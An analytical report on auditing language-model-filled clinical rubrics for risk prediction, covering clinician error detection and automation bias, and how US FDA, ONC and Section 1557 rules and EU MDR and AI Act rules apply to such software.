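Demirel and colleagues published a rubric of about 1,000 words for new hypertension. An auditor who reads it closely can find several things to test.

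| Instruction in the rubric | What could go wrong | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Grade risk factors as major, moderate or minor | The language model's opinion reaches the predictor | Remove the grades and retrain |
| List drugs that lower blood pressure | Some patients may already have hypertension | Leave these patients out and measure accuracy again |
| Record race or ethnicity | The predictor may learn who gets a diagnosis, not who gets the disease | Change the entry and compare the grades and scores |
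| Give the blood pressure trend per month, but its direction only above a yearly threshold | A program may compare the wrong units | Enter made-up readings with a known trend |
| Write "missing" for absent data | Other prompts in the pipeline specify "No data" or "NA" | Search the output for all three |

The grades conflict with the prompt that produced the rubric. According to that prompt, the model that fills in the rubric must not "make predictions, assign risk levels, or draw conclusions". But the rubric requires a severity grade for each group of risk factors and a scorecard that adds them up. It also includes recommendations for follow-up, such as a referral to a kidney specialist.

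Demirel and colleagues attribute the summaries' advantage with few labels partly to the lack of explicit risk interpretation in the filled rubrics. The hypertension rubric doesn't fit that explanation, though the hyponatremia rubric does follow the rule. The paper prints only these two in full, so someone would have to read the remaining 13 to find out how common the problem is.

The drug list may leak the outcome, which is a new diagnosis of hypertension within a year. A patient who already takes an ACE inhibitor may have had hypertension for years without this hospital recording it. In that case, the model predicts when the diagnosis will be recorded. The rubric also covers "resistant" blood pressure, which usually means hypertension that persists despite several drugs. But doctors prescribe some blood pressure drugs for heart failure or migraine, so a prescription doesn't prove that the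 patient has hypertension. The rubric helps by requiring the reason for each prescription, if the record contains it.

Whether this is a fault depends on the use. A hospital looking for undiagnosed hypertension would want those patients in the results, but a programme to prevent hypertension would waste places on them.

Race is harder to judge. Rates of hypertension differ between groups, so including race may make predictions more accurate. But a diagnosis requires a visit and a measurement, so if one group sees doctors less often, more of its cases will go undiagnosed and the predictor may underestimate its members' risk. Deleting the field would not be enough to prevent this. The language model could still read the patient's race in the record when it grades the risk factors, and other fields, such as socioeconomic barriers, may carry similar information. The hospital also needs to keep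 data on race outside the predictor to compare results between groups.

The trend instruction mixes up its units. It specifies a slope in mmHg per month, but its example of a meaningful change is 3 mmHg per *year*, which is 0.25 per month. A patient whose blood pressure rises by 1 mmHg a month gains 12 in a year and clearly qualifies, but a program that compared the monthly figure with 3 would report no meaningful trend. It makes sense to have both a programmer and a cardiologist read the rubric, because the programmer is more likely to spot this error and the cardiologist is more likely to question the drug list.

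### Comparing results between groups

Demirel and colleagues say that clinical use should require expert review and subgroup evaluation. Reviewers may find groups worth comparing by reading the rubric, but they need results for each group to measure the differences.

Small numbers are the main obstacle to checking whether a model works equally well for a small group of patients. The hypertension test set has 1,258 patients, of whom 159 receive the diagnosis. A group that makes up a tenth of the patients would have about 16 diagnoses. If the AUROC in that group were 0.72, its 95% interval would run from roughly 0.57 to 0.87, so even a difference of 0.10 from the other patients could be due to chance. A hospital may have to pool several years of data before it can tell.

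Testing many groups makes false alarms more likely. With 20 independent comparisons at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one is 64%. The auditor should therefore choose the most important groups in advance. The brain injury study suggests including the hospital site and whether the patient came from another hospital, as well as age, sex and race.

### Checking one patient's text

The closest evidence on how well a clinician checks a single description comes from messages and notes drafted by a language model. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal*, a summary for clinicians, Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with drafted replies, four of which contained errors. The physicians could edit each draft before "sending" it, and the researchers checked whether the errors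 remained.

On average, the physicians missed two thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one physician dealt with all four. Each draft was missed by at least 13 of the 20 physicians. There were about 53 misses out of 80 chances, so the four drafts must have been about equally hard, and one unusually subtle error doesn't explain the average. Afterwards, 90% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were trustworthy and 75% that they were safe to use, so a hospital that surveyed its doctors about such a tool would have received favorable answers.

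Other studies had better results. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* describes an audit of 50 drafted discharge notes that found one invention, a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Of the six physicians who worked with this draft, only the least experienced failed to remove the invention. A single error is weak evidence, however. *For the record*, a review of AI-written clinical notes, cites a drop in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% when humans reviewed notes produced by speech recognition.

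The difference is probably due to what the reviewers already knew. A doctor who has just treated a patient knows whether there was a splint, and a doctor who dictated a note knows what it should say. Someone reading a description of a long record may know almost nothing else about the patient. These readers will therefore probably detect errors at a rate closer to that in the message study, although an experiment with actual filled rubrics could prove this wrong.

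Suppose 10 of 100 descriptions contain a serious error. If reviewers miss two thirds of them, about seven remain, compared with about one if review removes errors as well as it did in the dictated notes.

Checking also takes time. In the simulations that *For the record* covers, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. That would use most of the six or seven minutes an outpatient doctor has for chart review per visit, and it is more than the roughly one minute an emergency physician has.

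Edit records are a poor measure of how well clinicians detect errors. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* reports that physicians changed a median of 9.0% of the words in 960 drafted visit notes and left 14.9% of the notes untouched. The average for individual physicians ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. A doctor may have left a note untouched after reading it carefully and finding it correct, or without reading it at all. Many edits also don't correct errors. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* found that clinicians corrected names, doses and test details, but also turned paragraphs into lists and moved text between sections.

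Omissions are especially hard to notice because the reviewer has to think of something that isn't on the page. The emergency audit found six omissions in the 50 drafts. For each one, the researchers checked the notes that the six physicians had written by hand for the same patient, and 21 of those 36 notes left out the same item. The researchers take this as a sign that the items weren't very important. It could also mean that doctors and language models tend to leave out the same things, in which case a doctor's review would rarely catch these omissions.

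### Automation bias

A description that contains an opinion, such as "elevated prior risk", can also change how the reader judges the patient. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes two forms of automation bias: errors of commission, in which a clinician follows wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it, and errors of omission, in which a clinician fails to act because the system gave no prompt. United States rules on decision support software take automation bias into account.

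*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. They saw suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
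|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the cases with misleading suggestions wrong. The drop in accuracy is measured against cases with correct suggestions, which probably helped the radiologists, so it overstates the harm relative to reading without AI. The suggestions were also wrong far more often than a good product's would be.

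Physician's Weekly reports that in a 2023 experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, 457 clinicians judged the likelihood of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease in written cases of acute respiratory failure. They saw two cases without AI, as a baseline, and six with AI predictions, three of which came from a deliberately biased model. About half also saw an explanation of each prediction.

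Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) reports that predictions from the normal model, shown with explanations, raised diagnostic accuracy by 4.4 percentage points over the baseline. Biased predictions lowered it by 11.3 points, and explanations didn't prevent the drop. These explanations openly highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

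With these figures, such a tool would raise average accuracy if fewer than about 28% of its predictions were biased. But if the biased predictions all concerned patients over 80, the tool would harm that group even while average accuracy improved. Clinicians who read explanations would not be a reliable safeguard, so the hospital would need to compare results by age.

Those explanations marked parts of an image, and a text description might work better because a doctor can compare it with the chart. However, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify. If that also holds for descriptions, doctors would rely most on the long, complicated ones they have the least time to check.

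Not every study finds that doctors adopt a model's output. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomized trial in real clinics. The researchers trained a classifier to tell from a physician's notes whether the consultation had used the chatbot, and it did little better than chance. They also found no significant differences in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. This is good evidence that the physicians didn't copy the chatbot's output wholesale, but it doesn't show that they would have noticed an error in it, since they may have largely ignored it.

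Most of the other evidence comes from artificial settings. According to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, most randomized studies of language models for diagnosis used fixed written cases or structured tasks instead of live consultations. In a real clinic, doctors can ask the patient questions but are also interrupted more often.

### Source links, warnings and forced checks

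Showing the source next to each statement is the most obvious remedy. *Evaluating AI Generated Summaries for Cancer Patients* (2026) describes a system that does this to help clinicians find errors and to strengthen their trust. These aims can conflict, because a doctor who sees that every sentence has a source may feel less need to open any of the sources. The physicians who reviewed EviDx's highlighted passages rated most of them useful, but those ratings don't measure how many errors a reader catches. Measuring that would take an experiment in which doctors review the same faulty descriptions with and without links.

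Marking uncertain fields could help a doctor with limited time decide which ones to check. Suppose a description has 200 fields, two of them wrong, and the system marks 20 as uncertain, including one of the errors. A doctor who checks only the marked fields finds that error with a tenth of the work of checking them all. But 20 checks at five seconds each still take 100 seconds, more than the emergency physician has. The other error is among the 180 unmarked fields, and the doctor may assume that field is correct because it has no warning.

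A system can also require the user to confirm the text. The Taiwanese hospitals that tried this with handover notes didn't consider it enough, and physicians who dismiss alerts in under two seconds would probably learn to click "confirmed" just as quickly. A better check would have the doctor enter the latest sodium from the laboratory screen before the description appears, so that the program can compare it with the value in the description. This would be practical for only one or two fields, which should be chosen because they strongly affect the score.

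Software can help find omissions. *OmitEHR* (2026) compares summaries of hospital stays with the patient records and ranks what may be missing. Two clinicians independently reviewed its top ten suggestions for each of 25 summaries, along with the top ten from a pipeline in which GPT-5 mini did the whole search.

| Result | *OmitEHR* | GPT-5 mini pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions that at least one clinician found meaningful | 141 of 250 | 83 of 250 |
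| Suggestions that both found meaningful | 71 of 250 | 17 of 250 |
| Summaries with at least one omission that both confirmed | 24 of 25 | 12 of 25 |

This lets doctors judge suggested omissions on the screen instead of searching for what is missing, which is much easier. But about four in ten suggestions seemed meaningful to neither clinician, and a busy doctor may start to ignore the list. The two clinicians also often disagreed. Of the 141 omissions that at least one of them considered meaningful, each accepted 106 on average, so a single reviewer would have passed over about a quarter. The experiment measured the quality of the suggestions, not whether seeing them helps doctors produce better summaries.

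A hospital can measure how well its reviewers catch errors by planting known ones in test descriptions and counting how many they find. Establishing the truth in real records takes much more work. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026) inserted unsupported diagnoses into patient records and examined whether they spread to new summaries. One clinician compared the summaries with the full records without knowing which records had been altered. The review covered only 24 pairs of summaries because that was all one clinician had time for.

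## United States rules on clinical decision support software

In the United States, clinical decision support software can stay outside the legal definition of a medical device, and so avoid review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), only if clinicians can review the basis of its recommendations for themselves. A readable feature description may therefore be valuable to a vendor even if it does not improve accuracy.

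### The four criteria

Congress created this exemption in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 29 January, sets out how the agency currently interprets it. Software has to meet all four criteria to qualify.

| Criterion | Meets it | Doesn't meet it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The software doesn't acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from a system that takes measurements from the body | Uses a potassium result from the record | Analyses the electrical trace of a heartbeat |
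| 2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information | Uses a radiologist's written report | Uses the scan itself |
| 3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment | Ranks treatment options for an irregular heartbeat | Calculates an insulin dose for a patient to take |
| 4. It enables the professional to review the basis of a recommendation independently, and not rely primarily on the software | Lists treatments for kidney failure and shows how the patient matches the guidelines | Suggests follow-up after a mammogram without disclosing its inputs |

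The guidance isn't binding, and a company may satisfy the law in some other way. A company can also decide that its product qualifies without asking FDA first, so a loose interpretation of the rules may go unnoticed for years.

The first criterion depends partly on how often a measurement is taken. One blood glucose result is medical information, but readings from a continuous glucose monitor are a *pattern*, FDA's term for repeated or sequential measurements of a signal. The agency acknowledges a continuum between the two and gives examples instead of a cutoff.

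Under the second criterion, information about a patient has to be relevant to care according to "well-understood and accepted sources", such as guidelines and peer-reviewed studies. A sodium result easily qualifies, but the phrase "overall: elevated prior risk" in one of Demirel and colleagues' patient summaries is more doubtful, because it is a language model's judgement and nobody can name its source. In a similar FDA example, software that drafts a summary of a radiologist's findings, with a diagnosis based on guidelines, can avoid enforcement unless the diagnosis depends on information that nobody can trace to accepted sources.

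The third criterion used to be a serious obstacle for risk scores. According to the law firm Covington, FDA's 2022 guidance required a list of options even where only one made clinical sense. If only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, FDA now exercises *enforcement discretion*. It doesn't intend to enforce the device rules in such cases, although it hasn't changed its interpretation of the statute. *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, a commentary by the law firm Cooley, points out that several of the new examples are risk scores.

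One of these scores predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. The FDA would not regulate this software, but it would if the software predicted an event in the next 24 hours or used genetic variants with no established relevance.

### What independent review requires

For the fourth criterion, FDA recommends that the software or its labelling provide:

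- the purpose of the product, its intended users and the patients it is for
- the medical information it needs as input, with instructions on how to obtain it, why it matters and what quality it must have
- a plain-language account of the method, the data behind it and the results of validation studies, including any groups of patients for whom performance is untested or varies widely
- the relevant facts about this patient and what remains unknown, such as missing, corrupted or unexpected values

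These recommendations apply however complex the software is, even if its method is a trade secret. FDA also wants clinicians to understand how the software applied its logic to each patient. The most important information should come first, with the rest available on request, because too much detail can make review harder.

FDA describes one product that would pass, which suggests follow-up for patients with chronic lung disease based on their age and daily step count. The screen compares the patient's steps over time with those of similar patients and warns the doctor if many days are missing or the counts vary a lot.

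A filled rubric could similarly show what is unknown through its "NA" entries. However, the script that converts Demirel and colleagues' rubrics to a table is instructed to write 0.0 when an error occurs. The clinician would then see a score based on a failed entry with no warning, even though FDA wants the software to display this kind of unknown.

The legal test concerns what the software is *intended* to enable, so a company could follow every FDA recommendation and still sell a product whose users miss most of its errors, as the primary care physicians did with faulty draft replies to patients. FDA says only that some developers may need usability testing. It does not specifically ask how often a language model's entries match the chart, although a developer could hardly describe the quality of the software's inputs honestly without measuring this.

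Urgent decisions are the main exception. FDA considers software for a critical, time-sensitive task to fail the fourth criterion, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review anything. It adds that urgency increases automation bias. Cooley criticizes the evidence for this, a single aeronautics paper from 2004, and notes that physicians make urgent decisions all the time. The experiments with radiologists and hospital clinicians are better evidence that people follow wrong suggestions, but they don't show how much worse this gets under time pressure. The simpler argument about time is stronger, because an emergency physician with about a minute for the whole record can't check 20 entries and the reasoning that connects them to a score.

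### A test case: example 31

FDA's example 31 is the most useful for judging descriptions because the software in it is sound in most respects. It reads the medical record, including the latest mammography report, and lists follow-up options for the doctor to consider. The developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites. The labelling states the software's purpose, users and patients, and the decision isn't urgent. FDA still classifies the software as a device, for three reasons: the doctor can't tell which information from the record the software considers, the labelling gives too little detail about the development and validation data, and nothing identifies the key variables behind a recommendation.

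FDA hasn't ruled on any of the pipelines in the table, so the entries are an analysis of how its reasoning would apply.

| FDA's objection | Embedding of the serialized record | Filled rubric, embedded again | Short linear model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undisclosed inputs | The software can show the text, but it may run to thousands of words | The completed form shows what reached the predictor | The software can show every question and answer |
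| Too little about the data | The developer can publish the details | The same | The same |
| Unidentified key variables | No number in the embedding has a meaning | The form doesn't show which entries mattered | The weights show how much each answer counted |

Demirel and colleagues tested the middle design most. It answers the first objection well, because a doctor can see that the form contains a sodium of 131 and a thiazide diuretic but has no field for heart failure. But the logistic regression works on an embedding of the form, so the doctor can't tell whether the 131 raised the score or had no effect. On a plain reading of example 31, the design would fail for that reason.

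A company might reasonably reply that the form is the basis of the recommendation, since the predictor receives nothing else about the patient. The guidance does allow alternative approaches. But a doctor who disagrees with a score needs to know what produced it, and a list of 20 entries doesn't show how much each one influenced the score.

The company could also add a list of "key variables" from an attribution method. FDA doesn't specify how to identify them or how accurate the list has to be, so an unreliable list could appear to comply while misleading the reader. It would be safer to change each patient's entries one at a time and show the effect on the score, provided the developer has tested whether these effects are larger than those of rewording alone.

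The table version of the rubric has named inputs, but boosted trees with more than 200 columns are hard to summarize without overloading the doctor or leaving out something that mattered. A short linear model is much easier to summarize. In Feng and colleagues' brain injury model, the screen could show that loss of consciousness added 1.58 to the score, beside the relevant sentence from the notes. The labelling would also have to disclose how accuracy differs between the two campuses, since FDA wants users to know where performance varies.

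That model would probably still be a device, because a decision about scanning a child with a head injury is urgent. The same group's ten-question kidney injury model is more likely not to be one, because doctors could use it days before a planned operation. In that respect it resembles another of FDA's examples, which estimates 90-day and one-year risks after a lung transplant to help with planning.

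A developer can meet the second objection with any design, readable or not, by describing the patients, the sites and the separation between training and test data. But the reported figures must not mislead. A doctor who saw only Demirel and colleagues' laboratory results from the balanced test sets would badly underestimate how common false alarms are.

FDA's guidance barely mentions AI, and Covington calls it silent on the subject. It lists "AI/ML techniques" as one possible method that a developer might have to summarize, but it doesn't address a product in which one model writes the inputs for another. The predictor might be simple enough to explain in a paragraph, but the language model that decided whether a note counts as "loss of consciousness" is not. The best available remedy is to show the source sentence beside the answer, so that the doctor can check the answer without understanding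 the model.

### Three prediction tasks

How software is classified depends as much on the prediction task as on the design. The classifications below are again this report's analysis, and small changes in the intended use could reverse them.

| Task | Closest FDA examples | Likely status |
|---|---|---|
| New hypertension within a year | Long-term cardiovascular risk, which FDA would leave alone | Outside FDA's enforcement, if doctors can review the basis |
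| Next sodium result | Daily blood panel (not a device); heart enzyme readings over 24 hours (a device) | Uncertain |
| Transfer to intensive care | Alerts for sepsis or deterioration (devices) | A device |

**Hypertension.** A one-year risk doesn't require action within minutes, and FDA generally treats routine blood pressure readings from separate visits as medical information. Demirel and colleagues' rubric also requires slopes and standard deviations, which is probably fine for a few clinic readings a year. If the record included readings every few minutes from a monitor, the software would be analysing a pattern and would fail the first criterion. The rubric's 36 blood pressure statistics are another weakness, since FDA warns against information overload. The hospital would do better to show the doctor the recent readings and the trend, and link to the rest.

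**Sodium.** In FDA's examples, software that interprets a hospital patient's daily metabolic panel, which includes sodium, and suggests several options for intravenous fluids isn't a device. Software that analyses repeated troponin results over 24 hours to estimate the size of a heart attack is a device, partly because FDA treats those results as a pattern. The 72-year-old woman in the synthetic case has three sodium readings over 19 days, which is much closer to the first example. A patient in intensive care with a reading every four hours is closer to the second.

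Timing is also a problem, because the "next" sodium result could be tomorrow's or next month's. A doctor planning a routine blood test has time to read the filled rubric, but one who has to decide tonight whether to stop a drug may not. FDA doesn't define "time-critical", as Covington also notes, and its examples suggest that the limit isn't simply 24 hours. FDA says that software supports time-critical decisions when it uses daily heart rate, oxygen and blood pressure to predict hospitalization for heart failure. A developer could reduce the uncertainty by limiting the product to outpatients and routine follow-up.

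The output also has to support a recommendation. A probability that the next sodium result will be abnormal does not, alone, give the doctor options to consider. Suggesting options, such as repeating the test or reviewing the diuretic, would fit the third criterion better than giving only that probability or an instruction to stop the drug.

An intensive care prediction that prompts staff to move a patient is the clearest case of a device. FDA lists alerts for life-threatening conditions such as sepsis as devices, along with software that looks for deterioration in hourly oxygen and heart rate readings. Even a perfectly completed rubric with a link behind every entry wouldn't change this, because FDA's objection is that staff lack time to review it. If a hospital used the forecasts only to plan how many beds to staff, the software might count as administrative support, which the law exempts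 separately.

A prediction task can therefore lose the exemption in the cases where descriptions would be least useful to the clinician. I think this is sensible. Clinicians have no time to check urgent alerts themselves, so evidence from testing has to replace that check.

### What FDA asks of software that is a device

FDA's most detailed advice on such products is its January 2025 draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*. Drafts can change, so a company should check for a final version before preparing an application.

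The draft covers the whole life of the product. FDA asks for a description of the model's inputs and outputs and of how the AI contributes to the intended use. It also asks where the development and test data came from, how well they represent the intended patients, how experts established the correct answers, and how the developer kept the two datasets apart. Developers should report results for subgroups and include a measure of uncertainty. The draft also covers plans for monitoring the product after release and labelling that users can understand. An appendix contains a sample *model card*, a short standard summary of what a model is for, how its developers built it and how well it performs.

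The hardest part of validating the descriptions is deciding what to test. If the screen shows the filled rubric to a doctor, a wrong entry can mislead the doctor even if the final score is right. The developer should therefore test the entries separately against the chart and report results for each important field, rather than treat the rubric as an internal step and test only the score. Demirel and colleagues haven't published such a comparison, so a company that adopted their method would have to begin by doing one.

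A company that builds on a commercial language model usually can't describe the data that model was trained on. The company can still describe the data used for the rubric and the predictor, and test the complete pipeline on patients from hospitals that weren't involved in development. Those tests would be more informative than a list of the language model's training sources, though they can't rule out that its training data included some of the test material.

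### Whether a new rubric or language model counts as a change

The maker of a device cleared through a 510(k) notification must file a new submission for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or for a major change in intended use. In a description pipeline, the maker may want to change the serialization, the rubric, the language model, the scripts, the embedding model or the predictor.

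In a *predetermined change control plan*, a company describes the changes it intends to make to a device, and FDA reviews the plan together with the device. The company can then make those changes without new submissions, as long as it follows the plan. Congress gave these plans a legal basis in 2022. FDA issued final guidance on such plans for AI in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025.

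The plan has three parts. The first describes each planned change. The second is a protocol that covers the data, the retraining, the tests and their pass marks, and how the update reaches users. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, individually and together.

The table applies these rules to the hyponatremia rubric. FDA has not published a decision on this kind of pipeline, so the last column is an interpretation.

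| Change | Effect | Likely treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Make the script recognize "mEq/L" again after a fault | Restores what FDA cleared | Test and document it; probably no new submission |
| Retrain the predictor on recent patients | New weights, same inputs | Suitable for a plan |
| Add a field for heart failure | New input and a retrained predictor | Suitable for a plan that names the field or a narrow group of fields |
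| Replace the language model | May change every description | Suitable only with strict tests |
| Predict heart attacks instead | New intended use | New submission |

Replacing the language model is one of the larger changes, even though it looks like routine maintenance. In Williams and colleagues' comparison, GPT-4 wrote much shorter emergency summaries than its predecessor. A switch like that changes the predictor's inputs even if nobody changes the predictor.

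A plan that allowed "future versions of the language model" would be too vague, because neither the company nor FDA could assess a model that doesn't exist yet. A better plan would fix the test in advance. For example, the company could keep 1,000 records with entries checked by doctors and set limits on how many entries may become wrong, how many patients may cross the treatment threshold, and how far the AUROC may fall overall and in named groups. The company would need a new submission before using any version that exceeded a limit.

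This works only while the old version remains available. If the language model's vendor withdraws that version and the replacement fails, the device maker may have to suspend the product while it waits for FDA's 510(k) decision. That usually takes months, a long gap for a hospital that relies on the score. The device maker can avoid this problem by running the language model itself or by using a script instead.

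The readable middle step does help with change control, because a developer can compare old and new filled rubrics field by field and see, for example, that a new version has stopped reporting thiazides. When an embedding model changes, the developer can't read the old or new numbers and has to infer from the scores what changed.

### Source attributes and their removal

A separate set of rules covers the record systems in which most hospitals run their models. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), certifies this software. Certification is voluntary, but more than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians use certified products, according to HHS (2023).

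Since January 2025, certified software that offers a predictive tool has had to give users 31 pieces of information about it, called *source attributes*, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). They cover who built and funded the tool, its intended patients, its known risks, its training data, its validation and its maintenance. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) gives the tool's output and its out-of-scope uses as examples. The requirement applies to tools supplied as part of the certified product, according to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026), so a model that a hospital builds itself isn't automatically covered.

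ONC has now abolished the requirement. In December 2025 it proposed removing 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and revising seven, one of them to "fully remove" what it called the AI "model card" requirements. The final rule, HTI-5, removes only 14 criteria but still eliminates the model card requirements. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the rule also ends developers' duty to manage the risks of their predictive tools. According to GAO's review for Congress, *Department of Health and Human Services*, the rule was published on 28 October 2026 and most of it takes effect on 28 December, so as of early December the old duties still apply for about three weeks.

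According to Nonalgorithmic, ONC's reasons were that clinicians rarely opened the model cards during care, that compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for FDA and the federal non-discrimination rule. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability* adds that the proposal cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility.

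The first reason is probably true but irrelevant. Most public comments opposed the removal, and some pointed out that the main readers were the hospital teams that buy and supervise such tools. Those teams have days to read a model card, rather than the seconds available to a clinician. Most hospitals with predictive AI use models from the vendor of their record system, so the rule covered the most common source of these models. Hospitals can still ask for the same information in their contracts, as Nonalgorithmic recommends, though a small hospital may lack the bargaining power to get it.

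Nonalgorithmic also slightly overstates the case when it argues that the non-discrimination rule is the only federal minimum requirement left for tools outside FDA's device review. A tool that is exempt under the four criteria must let clinicians examine its basis, and FDA's recommendations for that overlap with many source attributes, including the intended patients, the data and the validation results. But the recommendations are not binding, and FDA doesn't routinely see the products that claim the exemption, so in practice a hospital that wants this information will have to request it.

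Losing the attributes matters less for checking one patient's description, because the attributes described a tool in general and could never have shown that a particular sodium reading was wrong or that the predictor had not used it. A hospital that negotiates its own contract can ask for more useful information than the old rule required, such as the full rubric, error rates for each field and notice before the vendor changes the language model.

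### Section 1557

The non-discrimination rule, from Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, applies to hospitals, clinics and other organizations that receive money from the federal health department. A 2024 regulation bars them from discriminating by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability through their use of *patient care decision support tools*. The term covers any tool that supports clinical decisions, from a paper flowchart to a language model, whether or not the FDA considers it a device.

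Since May 2025, the organization must also make reasonable efforts to find out which of its tools use inputs that measure any of those six characteristics, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each of those tools. Both duties fall on the organization that uses the tool, even if a vendor built it. ONC relied on this rule when it justified HTI-5, and Nonalgorithmic still treated it as in force in November 2026.

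Nearly every clinical prediction model uses age or sex, so the search will find most of a hospital's tools. The rule doesn't forbid these inputs. Age is a strong and legitimate predictor of many diseases, and removing it could harm the patients the model is meant to help. The hospital has to check what the input does and act if it creates a risk.

A shared rubric makes it easy to check whether race is an input. The hypertension rubric has a field for race or ethnicity, and a reviewer only has to read the rubric once because it applies to every patient. With free-form summaries, the language model may mention race for some patients and not for others, so the hospital would have to search the summaries. With an embedding, the hospital would have to examine the serialized text, because the numbers alone wouldn't show whether race was an input.

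The language model may also have used race when it graded a patient's other risk factors, so finding the field doesn't complete the audit. The duty to search covers inputs that *measure* the six characteristics, but it doesn't clearly cover substitutes such as postcode or type of insurance. The general ban on discrimination still applies if using a substitute leads to unlawful treatment.

A hospital also can't tell from readable inputs whether the language model fills in the rubric less accurately for one group of patients, because the rubric looks the same for everyone. A hospital that takes this duty seriously should compare a sample of descriptions with the charts for each group, as well as checking the final scores. The source attributes would have given it a starting point, including whether a tool used demographic data. ONC is therefore removing information that hospitals could use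 to comply with the rule it cites as a safeguard.

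## European Union rules on medical software and high-risk AI

In the European Union, whether software counts as a medical device depends on its intended purpose. Letting clinicians review the basis of a recommendation doesn't exempt the software from medical device law, though it can in the United States. A readable description matters later, when the manufacturer has to document the product and the hospital has to supervise it.

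### When prediction software is a medical device

The main law is the Medical Device Regulation (MDR), Regulation (EU) 2017/745, which took effect on 26 May 2021, according to the European Commission. Article 2(1) covers software that its manufacturer intends for certain medical purposes in people, including the prediction and prognosis of disease. Software that estimates a patient's risk of hypertension is therefore almost certainly a device. Software that only forecasts how many beds a ward will need is not a device, because it has no medical purpose for any individual patient.

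Rule 11 in Annex VIII bases the risk class of software that informs diagnosis or treatment on the harm that the resulting decisions could cause. The examples in the table are interpretations, and a small change in the intended use could alter them.

| Possible harm | Class | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Death or irreversible deterioration | III | Deciding whether a child with a head injury needs a scan |
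| Serious deterioration or surgery | IIb | Predicting transfer to intensive care |
| Anything less | IIa | Predicting new hypertension within a year |

Software that predicts a patient's next sodium result could be class IIa for routine outpatient checks and class IIb on a hospital ward, since a severe fall in sodium can cause seizures. The class doesn't depend on whether the model's features are readable, so Feng and colleagues' brain injury model would stay in the same class if an embedding replaced its five questions.

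A *notified body* must assess products in class IIa or higher before they go on sale. Notified bodies are independent organisations that member states have authorised to examine devices. Hospitals that build their own software can avoid this assessment under Article 5(5) if they don't supply the software to anyone else and can justify why no equivalent product on the market meets their patients' needs.

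Even then, the software has to meet the general safety requirements in Annex I. Section 17.1 of that annex, which already applies, requires a design that ensures "repeatability, reliability and performance" in line with the intended use. A language model that fills in the same rubric differently on two runs is an obvious problem under this requirement, and the manufacturer would have to show that the differences don't affect the intended use.

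### When a device is also high-risk AI

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, adds a second set of duties. Under Article 6(1), a medical device that is itself an AI system is high-risk if device law requires a third party to assess it. Software in class IIa or above meets that condition. Filling in the rubric with a fixed script would not avoid the high-risk classification, because the predictor still learns from data.

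No notified body assesses a hospital's own software, so on a plain reading the software falls outside Article 6(1). It could still be high-risk under Annex III, which lists sensitive uses, including triage of emergency patients.

The Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), which brings together national device authorities, and the EU's AI Board have written joint guidance on how the Medical Devices Regulation and the AI Act fit together. The European Commission announced it on 19 June 2025 (*MDCG 2025-6*, 2025). According to OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2025-6* (2026), high-risk status doesn't change a product's device class. A manufacturer can keep one quality system and one set of technical documents for both laws, as long as they cover all the requirements of each. According to the guidance itself, MDCG's *Interplay between the Medical Devices Regulation*, it isn't legally binding, and only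 the EU's Court of Justice can give binding interpretations.

Most of the high-risk duties don't apply to devices yet because an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, has postponed them. The European Parliament announced its approval of the law on 16 June 2026 in *AI Act* (2026). The Council, which represents the member states, adopted the law on 29 June, according to Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that it was published on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July.

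The compliance deadline for AI in medical devices moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*). The uses in Annex III have an earlier deadline, 2 December 2027. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, the delay is meant to allow technical standards and guidelines to be ready before companies must comply.

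Products already on sale by the deadline come under the high-risk duties only if their design changes significantly. Replacing the language model in 2029 might therefore bring an older product under the AI Act for the first time.

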